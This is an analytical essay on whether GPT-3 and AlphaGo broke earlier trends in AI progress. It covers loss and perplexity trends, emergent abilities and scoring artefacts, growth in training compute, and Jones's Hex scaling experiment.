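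In November 2021, Matthew Barnett, who works on forecasting AI, joined the argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky with a graph of progress on Penn Treebank. GPT-3, the last point, was visibly below the earlier ones. Barnett called it a discontinuity, but "not a very shocking one," since ordinary progress would have reached the same perplexity in another year or two. He suggested that OpenAI had seen a chance to put a lot of compute into language models before anyone else did.

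His estimate depends on how fast loss had been falling. GPT-3's loss was 0.56 below GPT-2's, and 15 months separated the two models. If GPT-2 was on the trend, the lead works out as follows:

| Earlier fall in loss per year | Years of progress in 0.56 | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| 0.20 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.30 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

Barnett's one to two years therefore implies a rate of roughly 0.17 to 0.25 a year. That rate is plausible, but the data can't establish it. GPT-2's 35.8 was the only earlier record for a model of this type, and one point isn't enough to show a trend. Most of the other results come from systems trained on Penn Treebank's own training text, so a line through all the results would mix two different kinds of achievement. Ho and colleagues, who collected results like these from about 200 papers, found that evaluations also differed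 in how they tokenized and preprocessed text, and that there was relatively little data from before 2017.

Starting the count at GPT-2 also leaves out any lead GPT-2 had over the older trend. If GPT-2 was a year ahead of that trend, GPT-3 was a year further ahead of it than the table shows.

How far ahead of trend GPT-3 looks also depends on whether the trend is drawn in loss or perplexity. Barnett's estimate would also fit a straight line in perplexity, falling by about 5 to 7 points a year. That line cannot last, because perplexity cannot go below 1, and the line would get there from GPT-3's 20.5 in about three or four years. GPT-3's result looks further ahead of a straight line in loss than of one in perplexity.

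Publication dates add another error of about the same size as the lead. DeepMind trained Gopher, a larger and stronger language model than GPT-3, in December 2020 but did not announce it until a year later. On a graph of publication dates, Gopher appears a year and a half after GPT-3. GPT-3's training text included material from as late as October 2019, so the two training runs were at most 14 months apart.

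A ten-year lead is very unlikely, though, because it would require loss to have been falling by only 0.05 a year. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone halved the compute needed for a given loss about every eight months. With Kaplan's exponent, that lowers loss by about 5% a year, or roughly 0.17 at GPT-2's level, before counting any growth in compute. A reasonable guess is that GPT-3 was one or two years ahead of the trend GPT-2 had set, and it may have been somewhat further ahead of the older trend.

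Barnett's critics mostly did not dispute the calculation. They objected that nobody knew which abilities would come with a given perplexity, so perplexity could improve smoothly even if the abilities that mattered jumped.

### On the curve but early

People often argue that GPT-3 was continuous progress by citing the scaling law rather than dates. An exchange in the comments on *A prior for technological discontinuities* shows the problem with this. The post estimated how often technologies jump by going through 50 of them from a Wikipedia list, and remarked in passing that GPT-3 was "maybe a discontinuity for language models." This baffled one reader, who said that OpenAI had found a law, tested whether it still held, and found that it did, which seemed an almost perfect example of continuous progress. Another replied that the law was irrelevant, and that the things to look at were how far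 GPT-3 had lowered the record perplexity and how long its training had taken.

A model can fit a scaling law perfectly and still be any number of years ahead of the trend, because the law relates loss to compute, while AI Impacts measures discontinuities in years. Suppose the compute used in the largest training run grows tenfold every two years. Under Kaplan's law, the lowest loss then falls by 11% every two years. If one laboratory suddenly uses a hundred times as much compute as the last record-holder, its loss is 21% lower, exactly as the law predicts. But at the usual rate of growth, that result would have taken four years, so the model is four years early.

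If a model performs as the law predicts for its compute but better than expected for its date, the jump came from spending rather than an unexpected discovery. The first reader made this point in reply, adding that jumps in spending are easier to foresee. The reader also predicted that GPT-3 would not be a discontinuity even by date, because spending had not jumped in 2020. The reader thought an earlier jump in 2018 or 2019 was possible, but doubted it.

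A third participant, apparently the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, thought both of them had made discontinuities sound too rare. He said AI Impacts had counted several jumps as discontinuities even though they came from sudden investment. He also said there is no single correct metric, because a model might be on trend in perplexity but far ahead in reasoning, common sense or writing code, and a jump in any strategically important ability would matter. But he agreed that GPT-3 was probably not a discontinuity in any of these, because it continued the trend set by earlier GPT models, including their trend in spending.

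His warning about metrics is sound, but it makes the continuous view harder to test fairly. Anyone who can search through every ability afterwards will nearly always find one that jumped. Naming the ability beforehand would be a better test, but nobody in the exchange did that.

### Where the break in language modelling came

Later reconstructions suggest that the biggest changes came before and after GPT-3. Ho and colleagues fitted a modified scaling law to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with an added term that assumes algorithms improve at a steady rate. They estimated that larger models and more data accounted for about 93% of the fall in perplexity between an early transformer language model from 2018 and GPT-3, and more efficient use of them for about 7%.

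In their account, compute rose sharply around 2018 and 2019, then went back to growing at its earlier rate. This supports the first reader's view that spending did not jump in 2020, but it is evidence against the guess that there had been no earlier jump either. If GPT-3 looks ahead of the long-run trend, much of that lead may have built up in the two years before it.

The fitted law assumes that algorithms improve steadily, so it cannot show whether any single model was a jump. But the team also tested for a change of pace at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Only 2017, the year the transformer appeared, stood out clearly, and they did not consider this strong evidence of a drastic speed-up. They estimated that the transformer was equivalent to about a sevenfold increase in compute, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 46 times, or nearly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

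*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that progress was less even. Based on experiments, it attributes 72% of the measured efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to replacing LSTMs, an older type of network, with transformers. It attributes most of the rest to switching from Kaplan's division of the compute budget to Chinchilla's. GPT-3 used the transformer, which was already three years old, and came out two years before the Chinchilla correction.

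On this account, a very large innovation caused no obvious break in the record because its benefit depends on scale. At small scales, older designs can be as efficient as transformers or more so. The transformer's advantage grew as developers spent more on compute, which spread what might have been one large jump over several years. Yudkowsky could reasonably say that a single architectural idea produced most of the progress, as he expected, and Christiano could say that the measured trend still stayed fairly smooth.

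### The trend since 2022

Perplexity on Penn Treebank is no longer much use for following progress, and most individual benchmarks go out of date within a few years because models reach the top of the scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. They assume that

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

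where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests together. The team fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

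The research group Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index does not show whether GPT-3 was a discontinuous jump, because the series in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) starts with GPT-3.5 in March 2022, nearly two years after GPT-3.

In their 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues found that the trend has since become steeper, with the best models gaining 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and 0.69 a year afterwards. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the length of tasks models can complete also accelerated from October 2024, but by a smaller amount, 40%.

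A bend of this kind is different from a discontinuity. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scored 2.16 on the 2025 paper's scale in September 2024. The best June 2024 model in the paper's list of notable systems had scored 1.81. The gap of 0.35 is about one year of progress at the old rate, and it took three months, so o1-mini was about nine months early. That is close to GPT-3's lead in parameters. But if progress continues at twice the old rate, the lead over the old trend grows by about a year every year, and after ten years it would reach AI Impacts' threshold without any single model having made a large jump.

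The evidence for acceleration is fairly good in some fields and poor in others. When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on synthetic data that contained no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average. Epoch AI later compared how well eight possible curves predicted results that had not been used to fit them. Three of its four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and all three concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers. Results on the fourth, a test that gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools, fit a single straight line.

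Equal steps on the index also need not mean equal gains in capability, even though they look equal on a graph. *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 may not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130, because the statistical model sets the spacing. A different S-shaped curve or another set of benchmarks could stretch one part of the scale and change how sharp the bend looks. Even so, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes the index as the main test of whether a new model breaks the trend, because a benchmark can reveal a change of pace even if it misses important parts of real-world performance.

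## GPT-3, 2020: whether new abilities appeared suddenly

GPT-3's loss was close to what the scaling law predicted, and it arrived perhaps a year or two early. But many people who tried it felt it could do things GPT-2 could not do at all, such as adding three-digit numbers or picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. On the discontinuous view, a smooth trend in loss can mislead because the abilities people care about appear suddenly even as loss falls steadily.

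*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the idea with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports that it seems to be improving on some benchmark. When it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. Anyone who later finds the right scale will see the same rate of progress throughout.

### Gwern's reply to Barnett

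Gwern, a writer who had argued that larger models would keep gaining abilities, replied to Barnett's graph that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on Penn Treebank. Gwern argued that a score of 0.80 bits per character (another form of loss) doesn't explain why a model that reaches it should be useful when one at 0.90 is largely useless and one at 0.95 is a toy. OpenAI's researchers may have had faith in scale, Gwern wrote, but in 2015 they could not have said that interesting behaviour would begin at around a billion parameters and become impressive at around 100 billion. Gwern asked Barnett to name anyone who had predicted in 2018 what GPT-2 would do at 1.5 billion parameters, and that few-shot learning would follow at about ten times that size.

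Barnett could not name anyone, but he thought the question was much narrower than his claim. He was claiming only that a competent observer in 2018 could have extrapolated the charts to roughly GPT-3's measured performance. He added that a failure to predict something counts against a theory only if its supporters were making predictions. Another participant countered that a method for forecasting abilities from a model's size would be extremely valuable, so if the gradual view supplied one, somebody would probably have used it.

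That is a good argument against relying on perplexity to forecast particular abilities. It does not show that the abilities came suddenly, because an ability can improve gradually without anyone forecasting it. Another commenter compared perplexity to the number of transistors on a chip. No one could have used that trend to predict when the iPhone would appear, but people could tell from it that more surprises of the same kind were coming.

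Yudkowsky sided with Gwern. He complained of a "shell game" in which people point to smooth trends underlying abilities that jump, then tell everyone to expect gradual abilities. He wrote that someone who had watched AI develop on a few other planets could use loss to predict the jumps, but nobody has that experience. In September 2021, in reply to Christiano's essay, he had written that one could look at the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and say that "a whole bunch of stuff just seemed to simultaneously click." He did not list what had clicked, but OpenAI had published enough results to check his impression.

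### Scores at eight model sizes

Brown and colleagues gave the same tests to all eight of their models. The table shows the percentage each model scored with examples in the prompt.

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Removing stray symbols from a word | TriviaQA | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 7.0 | 50.2 |
| 350 million | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 16.3 | 56.2 |
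| 760 million | 3.5 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 26.5 | 56.8 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 0.6 | 4.2 | 32.1 | 60.0 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 0.8 | 6.6 | 42.3 | 64.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.9 | 11.0 | 51.6 | 63.6 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.4 | 27.3 | 57.5 | 66.9 |
| 175 billion | 100 | 80.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 73.2 |

(The SuperGLUE scores come from the development set. On the hidden test set GPT-3 scored 71.8.)

Scores on general knowledge, the SuperGLUE language tasks and most other tasks in the paper improved fairly steadily as the models grew, but two-digit addition improved suddenly. A fiftyfold increase in size, to 6.7 billion parameters, raised accuracy by only ten points, to 12%. Doubling the model to 13 billion parameters then raised it to 56%.

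The jump in three-digit addition is harder to interpret because OpenAI trained no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters. That step is more than thirteenfold, while the others are twofold or threefold. It covers nearly four doublings, so the gain averages about 19 points per doubling, which is steep but much less abrupt than it looks in the last two rows. One participant in the 2021 discussion made this point about AI in general, saying that an ability may rise along a continuous S-shaped curve, but developers enlarge their models in big steps, so a single step can take a model well up the curve with no warning in between.

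Memorisation does not explain the result. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17 of them. GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation. However, the model size at which the jump appears depends on the prompt. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 73% on two-digit addition with one example in the prompt, but only 55.5% with fifty.

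Some people regarded few-shot learning as the new ability. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* described it as "mostly absent" in GPT-2. Brown and colleagues stressed that larger models often gained more from examples. But examples also helped their 1.3-billion-parameter model, which was slightly smaller than GPT-2 and trained on different text, raising its TriviaQA score by 12 points and its SuperGLUE score by 10. For GPT-3 the gains were 7 and 15 points. On these tests, few-shot learning grew unevenly with size and did not first appear at GPT-3's 175 billion parameters.

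The stray-symbol task is better evidence of something new. The model is given a word such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" and must recover "succession". GPT-3 did this 8% of the time from an instruction alone and 67% of the time with examples. Such puzzles are unlikely to be in its training text, so it was probably learning the task from the prompt. However, smaller models also had some success at this task.

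### Wei and colleagues on emergent abilities

Two years later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected many results of this kind in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Scores on tests of such an ability stay near chance until models reach a certain scale, then rise well above chance.

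One of Wei and colleagues' examples was an arithmetic test that combined three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. Scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² operations of training compute for GPT-3's family, and at 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ operations for Google's LaMDA models. A forecaster who used GPT-3's threshold to predict LaMDA's would therefore have been too low by a factor of about five. Wei and colleagues warned that these thresholds are not fixed, and that better training data might lower them.

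Their best illustration of unpredictability was the task of deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, on which GPT-3 had scored no better than chance. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 failed because it processes text in only one direction, and they suggested trying a model of similar size that works in both. But Google's PaLM, which also works in one direction, later did better than chance when Google scaled it from 62 to 540 billion parameters.

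Methods of using a model can be emergent too. On mathematical word problems, asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering worked better than asking for the answer directly only when the model had more than about 100 billion parameters.

Wei and colleagues already saw that scoring might explain some of the jumps. If a test gives credit only for answers that are right in every character, models can improve steadily for a long time before their scores rise. In six tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer fell as small models got larger, even while their scores stayed flat. They didn't think this was the whole explanation, because sudden gains also appeared on multiple-choice questions, which don't require a long, exact answer. They also couldn't predict from the falling loss at what size the score would start to rise sharply.

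By October 2020, OpenAI had seen both gradual and stepwise improvement in the GPT-3 family. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* reports that loss on the correct answer fell smoothly as models grew, in arithmetic and in a small quiz about American presidents. It also describes "phases of learning" in the quiz. Tiny models gave the right names almost no probability. Larger ones answered with a president's name, but gave "George Washington" whether the question asked for the first or the second president. Only still larger models got both right.

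### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that emergent abilities may be a "mirage" produced by the researcher's choice of metric. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports their claim that nonlinear or discontinuous metrics create apparent jumps, while linear or continuous metrics show smooth, predictable change in the same models.

The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose an answer is n tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, given that the earlier ones were right. Then

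chance of a fully correct answer = pⁿ

For an answer of ten tokens:

| Accuracy per token | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 80% is a large improvement, but the model still fails an all-or-nothing test nearly nine times in ten. The smaller improvement from 80% to 99% turns a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

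Scoring can create a jump even when the answer is a single word. If a test counts only the model's top choice, a model that gives the wrong answer, "George Washington", a probability of 45% and the right answer 40% gets no credit, but it would get full credit if the two probabilities were swapped. This may account for some of the multiple-choice jumps that Wei and colleagues thought scoring could not explain.

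GPT-3's addition results are a good test of how much the explanation accounts for. If every answer had three digits and the model got each one right independently, the per-digit accuracy would be the cube root of the score: about 11% for the smallest model, 21% at 6.7 billion parameters, 44% at 13 billion and 93% at 175 billion. These estimates are rough, because some answers have four digits and mistakes in neighbouring digits tend to occur together. Per-digit accuracy rises much less dramatically than the scores themselves (0.2%, 0.9%, 8.4% and 80.4%), but its curve still bends sharply upwards after 6.7 billion parameters.

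The size of GPT-3's jump, expressed in years, depends heavily on the score used. Measured by fully correct sums, GPT-3 is about 175 years ahead of a straight line drawn from the smallest model through the 6.7-billion-parameter one. Measured by per-digit accuracy, it is about 11 years ahead, and by the loss that this accuracy implies, about three. This assumes that the models appeared in order of size and that the record model size grew elevenfold a year, as it did between GPT-2 and Turing-NLG. The line's starting point is uncertain, since the smallest model got only about three of 2,000 sums right. But all three figures describe the same set of answers, so "years ahead of trend" means little for an ability that starts near zero unless people agree on the score.

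### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, later concluded that an ability appears when a model's loss on its training task falls to a tipping point, and that this point remains even under continuous metrics. They proposed defining emergence by loss instead of model size, calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

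This result supports both sides a little. It supports Gwern's claim that a small drop in loss can separate a useless model from a useful one. It also makes loss more informative than Gwern allowed, because once researchers know the loss at which an ability appears in one family of models, they can look for it at the same loss in another. They still have to find that loss the first time, which was Yudkowsky's complaint about other planets.

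A flat average score can also hide changes in performance. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) separated easy multiple-choice questions from hard ones. Below the threshold, performance on the two groups moved in opposite directions as models grew, so the average hardly changed. The average rose sharply after the two trends stopped cancelling out. Tracking the groups separately may therefore make the rise easier to predict, although the overall score still jumps.

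A smooth average curve can also hide an all-or-nothing split between training runs. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that continuous metrics remove some jumps but that others persist. For instance, when researchers train the same model from different random starting points, the results can form two separate clusters, depending on whether the run acquired the ability. If larger models acquire it in a greater share of runs, the average rises gradually even though almost no run partly acquires it.

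Whether new abilities appeared suddenly was still an open question in late 2026. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes emergent abilities as capabilities that appear suddenly, but reports that this suddenness is disputed. The evidence suggests that all-or-nothing scoring made many of the early examples, probably including GPT-3's arithmetic, look more sudden than they were, but it does not explain every case.

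### Barnett and Christiano on GPT-3's abilities

Barnett accepted that arithmetic might not improve smoothly as perplexity falls, but he expected such exceptions to be much rarer than smooth relationships. As an example of a smooth relationship, he cited a Google paper on a chatbot, in which people rated whether its replies were sensible and specific. The ratings rose almost in a straight line as perplexity fell. He also found it somewhat suspicious that the abilities people called discontinuous were usually ones nobody had measured.

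GPT-3's own results mostly support his view, since addition was unusual among the tests OpenAI ran. Wei and colleagues drew many of their examples from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. Because they were looking for jumps, their list shows that jumps happen but is weak evidence of how common they are.

In September 2021, Yudkowsky asked Christiano how he would measure the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and whether his measure would capture the change in quality that so many people felt. Christiano wanted to talk about an actual application. He also said that a lot of progress was to be expected from spending a hundred times more money, and that GPT-3 was "still really dumb." Yudkowsky agreed that it had very few uses, but gave a different reason, which was that its abilities were not quite right and not quite complete.

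When the argument resumed that autumn, Christiano said he was happy to make gradual forecasts about benchmarks, jobs or money, and invited Yudkowsky to suggest other measures if those were wrong. Yudkowsky answered that the important events are milestones, which are hard to define in advance. He thought "GPT-3 started to be useful without retraining" described a real change but would not work as a bet. Christiano's request is fair, because a jump that people can identify only in hindsight is weak evidence for any theory. But Yudkowsky also has a point, since few-shot learning would have been an odd thing to bet on in 2018, when hardly anyone was measuring it.

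### Nostalgebraist's doubts about scale

In *larger language models may disappoint you* (nost, 2021), the blogger nostalgebraist argued that people were reading too much into bigger models. The main claim is that most of the recent advance had already happened in the smallest of the new models, and that scale mainly made their abilities more reliable and easier to bring out. Nostalgebraist drafted the essay in July 2021, left it unfinished, and no longer fully endorsed it when publishing it that November.

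The essay's strongest argument is that few-shot tests measure two abilities together. A model trained to continue text has to identify the task from the prompt before it can do it. Larger models get better at both, but readers tend to credit the whole improvement to doing the task. The essay cites experiments by another blogger, janus, on translating French into English. Without examples, GPT-3 often failed because it did not attempt a translation, and it might just repeat the French. Once the instruction was clear enough, adding examples did not help, because GPT-3 could already translate and the examples had only shown that a translation was wanted.

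nost recommended finding out what a model can do by training it directly on the task, so that it doesn't have to guess what is wanted. On most tasks, GPT-3 given examples in its prompt did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a model about 500 times smaller. So either GPT-3 could do far more than the few-shot tests showed, or the extra size had added very little. A later note in the essay mentions a method, published in March 2021, for tuning a GPT model's prompt automatically. It made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size on SuperGLUE. Some of the abilities that seemed to arrive with GPT-3 were therefore already present in smaller models and could be brought out with the right method.

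This weakens the case for a jump in underlying ability more than the case for a jump in usefulness. A model that can do what users ask without special training is more useful to them, even if a smaller model could have done the same job after such training.

The essay also gives a theoretical reason to expect gradual improvement. Loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token, so raising p from 1% to 2% reduces the loss as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. Training therefore rewards a model most for improving where it is worst, and nost expected every ability to improve gradually from a low level, with arithmetic the only known exception. The argument shows that a small improvement would reduce the loss, but not that a small improvement is possible. Adding numbers may require several parts of a procedure to work together before any of them helps. The essay's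 later notes report early BIG-Bench results from May 2021, in which two of the four example tasks improved smoothly and two seemed to improve suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

One of OpenAI's results did follow the gradual pattern. Brown and colleagues asked people to tell short news articles written by their models from real ones. People were right 76% of the time for the smallest model, 55% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 52% for GPT-3, where guessing would give 50%. nost cautioned that an average of 52% could come from many bland, convincing articles and an occasional absurd one, rather than from every article baffling readers. In one long sample, GPT-3's summary of a Harry Potter film had Dumbledore die and later appear alive in hospital.

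### Whether partial success is worth anything

Whether such lapses matter depends on how the model is used. An invoice total with one wrong digit is useless, so an all-or-nothing score suits it, but a translation with one wrong word is usually still worth having. Gwern had to read 50 to 100 of GPT-2's poems to find one worth keeping, but only about five of GPT-3's. A model that succeeds a fifth of the time is already useful to someone who can throw away the failures, and each further improvement helps a little more.

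Yudkowsky compared GPT-3 to a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations and is almost worthless economically. If a journey contains a hundred situations, the car completes 37% of its journeys, and raising its success rate per situation to 99.9% increases that to 90%. Smooth progress on each situation would therefore make the car useful quite suddenly, and this would be hard to predict from a graph of the success rate per situation without knowing how many situations a journey contains.

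But if someone can catch each mistake and let the car retry once, the car that handles 99% of situations completes 99% of its journeys. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* describes the debate as shifting in this direction, from whether a metric is continuous to what a score on it shows about mastery of the task. How suddenly better models become useful depends on what share of real work allows mistakes to be caught and corrected, and neither perplexity nor the tests in OpenAI's paper measured that.

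## Whether a jump bought with computing power and staff counts

DeepMind put more people and far more hardware on Go than anyone before it, and GPT-3 took about 160 times as much training compute as GPT-2. If spending explains most of a jump, a defender of the continuous view can argue that the technology was improving smoothly and only the budget rose suddenly. The strength of this argument depends on how unusual the spending was and how much of the improvement it bought.

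### Training compute from AlexNet to GPT-3

In *AI and Compute* (2018), OpenAI estimated that the training compute of the largest experiments rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017. That is a doubling every 3.4 months, or about tenfold a year, whereas before 2012 compute had doubled about every two years. It grew faster partly because chips improved, but mainly because researchers kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three.

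| System | Date | Training compute (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 0.006 |
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 4 |
| Google's neural translation system | September 2016 | 79 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 1,860 |
| AlphaZero, on reaching AlphaGo Zero's level | December 2017 | about 230 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 22 |
| Meena, a Google chatbot | January 2020 | 1,300 |
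| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3,640 |

(The figure for AlphaGo Zero comes from Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*. Those for AlphaGo Fan, GPT-2 and Meena come from the current database of Epoch AI.)

OpenAI's trend stopped holding almost as soon as OpenAI had described it. Alex Lyzhov pointed out in *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) that no system used more training compute than AlphaGo Zero until GPT-3, two and a half years later, and GPT-3 used only about twice as much. The compute used in the largest training runs grew by about ten doublings between 2015 and 2018 but by less than one in the next three years. An experiment would have had to be roughly 100 times larger than GPT-3 to return to the trend.

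Growth in training compute has been slower and steadier over longer periods. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommends a figure of four to five times a year for 2010 to 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models, and Epoch AI gives the same rate for leading language models since 2020, with a range of four to six. The largest training run on Epoch AI's list is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 1,600 times as many as GPT-3.

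AlphaGo Zero's lead in compute therefore depends on which line one draws:

| Trend | Record expected in October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero early by |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year from Google's translation system | 910 | 4 months |
| Fivefold a year from Google's translation system | 430 | 11 months |
| Fivefold a year, traced back from GPT-3 | 55 | 26 months |

AlphaGo Zero was between a few months and two years ahead of the trend in compute. AlphaZero's figure of 230 is below both trend lines that start from the translation system, and only about nine months ahead of the one traced back from GPT-3.

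Researchers who fit trends in training compute usually treat AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master as outliers. According to Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models*, they were the first systems to use more than 10²³ operations, over ten times as many as any earlier system. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected 123 notable systems and analysed those that set compute records separately. For record-setters since 2016, a straight line on a logarithmic scale accounts for 93% of the variation without these two programs, but only 66% with them. Epoch AI also left them out of its estimate of recent growth at the frontier, because it considers them unusual systems that spent most of their compute generating games. Including them lowers its estimate of growth since 2018 from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year.

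Leaving out the two programs is sensible for forecasting the next language model. But it isn't evidence that compute grew smoothly, because both programs are among the disputed cases.

Sevilla and colleagues also found an earlier break in late 2015, when AlphaGo began a separate group of very large models two to three orders of magnitude above the previous trend. They suggest that big companies' budgets made this possible. However, they chose the group's members by eye and found a statistical rule to match afterwards, and they say they are not confident in the distinction. They found no consistent trend among game-playing systems alone.

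Even the size of AlphaGo Zero's training run is open to dispute. Epoch AI's current database lists it as 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations, about 250 times less than the older estimate and below the figure for the 2016 translation system. Epoch AI gives no reason for the change, but the new figure probably leaves out self-play. AlphaGo Zero evaluated about 1,600 positions to choose each move, while training the network on one position takes about as much compute as three evaluations. Leaving out self-play would therefore shrink the total by a factor of several hundred. Since DeepMind had to pay for the self-play, the larger figure better measures what the result cost.

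GPT-3 was not an outlier in training compute. It used 2.8 times as much as Meena, which Google had published four months earlier. At a growth rate of fivefold a year, compute would have risen by a factor of 1.7 in those four months, so GPT-3 was about four months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI also projected the compute of later models from GPT-3, assuming fourfold growth a year. It got 10²⁵ operations for the date of GPT-4 and 4 × 10²⁵ for the date of Google's Gemini Ultra, while its estimates for the actual models are 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵. If GPT-3 had been far above the trend, these projections would have been too high.

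GPT-3 looks more exceptional when compared with GPT-2, partly because GPT-2 used little compute for its date. By the end of 2019, other language models had used more than ten times as much. Language models were catching up with the rest of AI in compute at the time, and Epoch AI finds that their compute grew 9.5-fold a year from 2017 to 2024. Even at that rate, GPT-3 was a year ahead of a trend line starting at GPT-2, which is close to Barnett's estimate of its lead in perplexity.

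### Jones's experiment with Hex

Working out how much of AlphaGo's strength DeepMind bought requires knowing how playing strength depends on compute. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this for AlphaZero's method in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect two opposite sides. Hex has simple rules, and an experimenter can make it harder just by enlarging the board.

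Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and training runs varied in length. He saved 2,800 versions during training and had every pair for the same board size play 1,024 games. An existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so he could measure how far each version's rating was from perfect play. All the training took about 500 hours of ordinary graphics-card time.

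For each board he then took the best rating that any network had reached with a given amount of training compute. The resulting curve has the same shape on every board. With very little compute, training achieves nothing and the program plays at random. Past a certain amount, its rating climbs steadily, and finally it levels off at perfect play. On the climbing part,

gain in Elo ≈ 500 × log₁₀(new compute / old compute)

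In Hex, ten times the compute adds 500 points and twice the compute adds about 150. A player with twice the compute therefore wins roughly two games in three. Jones credits Christiano with pointing out a toy model that behaves the same way. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins, so a player with twice as many draws wins two times in three. Training in Hex may amount to collecting strategies in proportion to compute, though Jones says the match may be a coincidence.

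Larger boards shift the curve by regular amounts. Each extra row and column multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven, and the compute needed to improve at all on random play by four. Curves from small boards predicted those for larger ones well, and the predictions improved quickly as more board sizes were added.

Jones had wondered whether strength would jump at some level of compute, which might mean the network had learned a key insight. He found no such jump. He cautioned that the smooth scaling might be specific to Hex, but *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

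This is good evidence that AlphaZero's method gains strength gradually as compute increases. It provides little evidence about the effect of changing the method, because Jones used the same algorithm throughout and varied only compute and board size. The experiment therefore can't test Yudkowsky's claim that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go by adding a small number of new ideas to existing ones.

Jones also varied how much a trained program searches during a game. On the 9×9 board, a program with ten times as much training could match the same opponents using about a fifteenth of the compute during play. This surprised him at first, because playing a game seems to need much less compute than training. His explanation is that search during a game has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

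The trade-off between compute used in training and in play matters for earlier attempts to adjust AlphaGo Zero's lead for hardware, because a fair adjustment would have to count both. Christiano subtracted two years for the machines it used during play, but AlphaGo Zero played on a twelfth as many TPUs as the version that beat Lee Sedol. Although this makes its compute use look small, Jones's estimate of the trade-off implies that DeepMind could have achieved the same reduction with about eight times as much training.

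### How much of the jump DeepMind bought

AlphaGo Zero used about 420 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Fan. If Elo rose with compute at the same rate in Go as in Hex, that increase would be worth about 1,300 points. The actual gap was 2,041 points. On this rough estimate, compute accounts for nearly two-thirds of the gain and better design for the rest. The rate may well be different in Go, and the two programs used different algorithms, so the split could easily be half and half. But the estimate is consistent with DeepMind's tests, in which changes to the network's design added more than a thousand points without any extra games to learn from.

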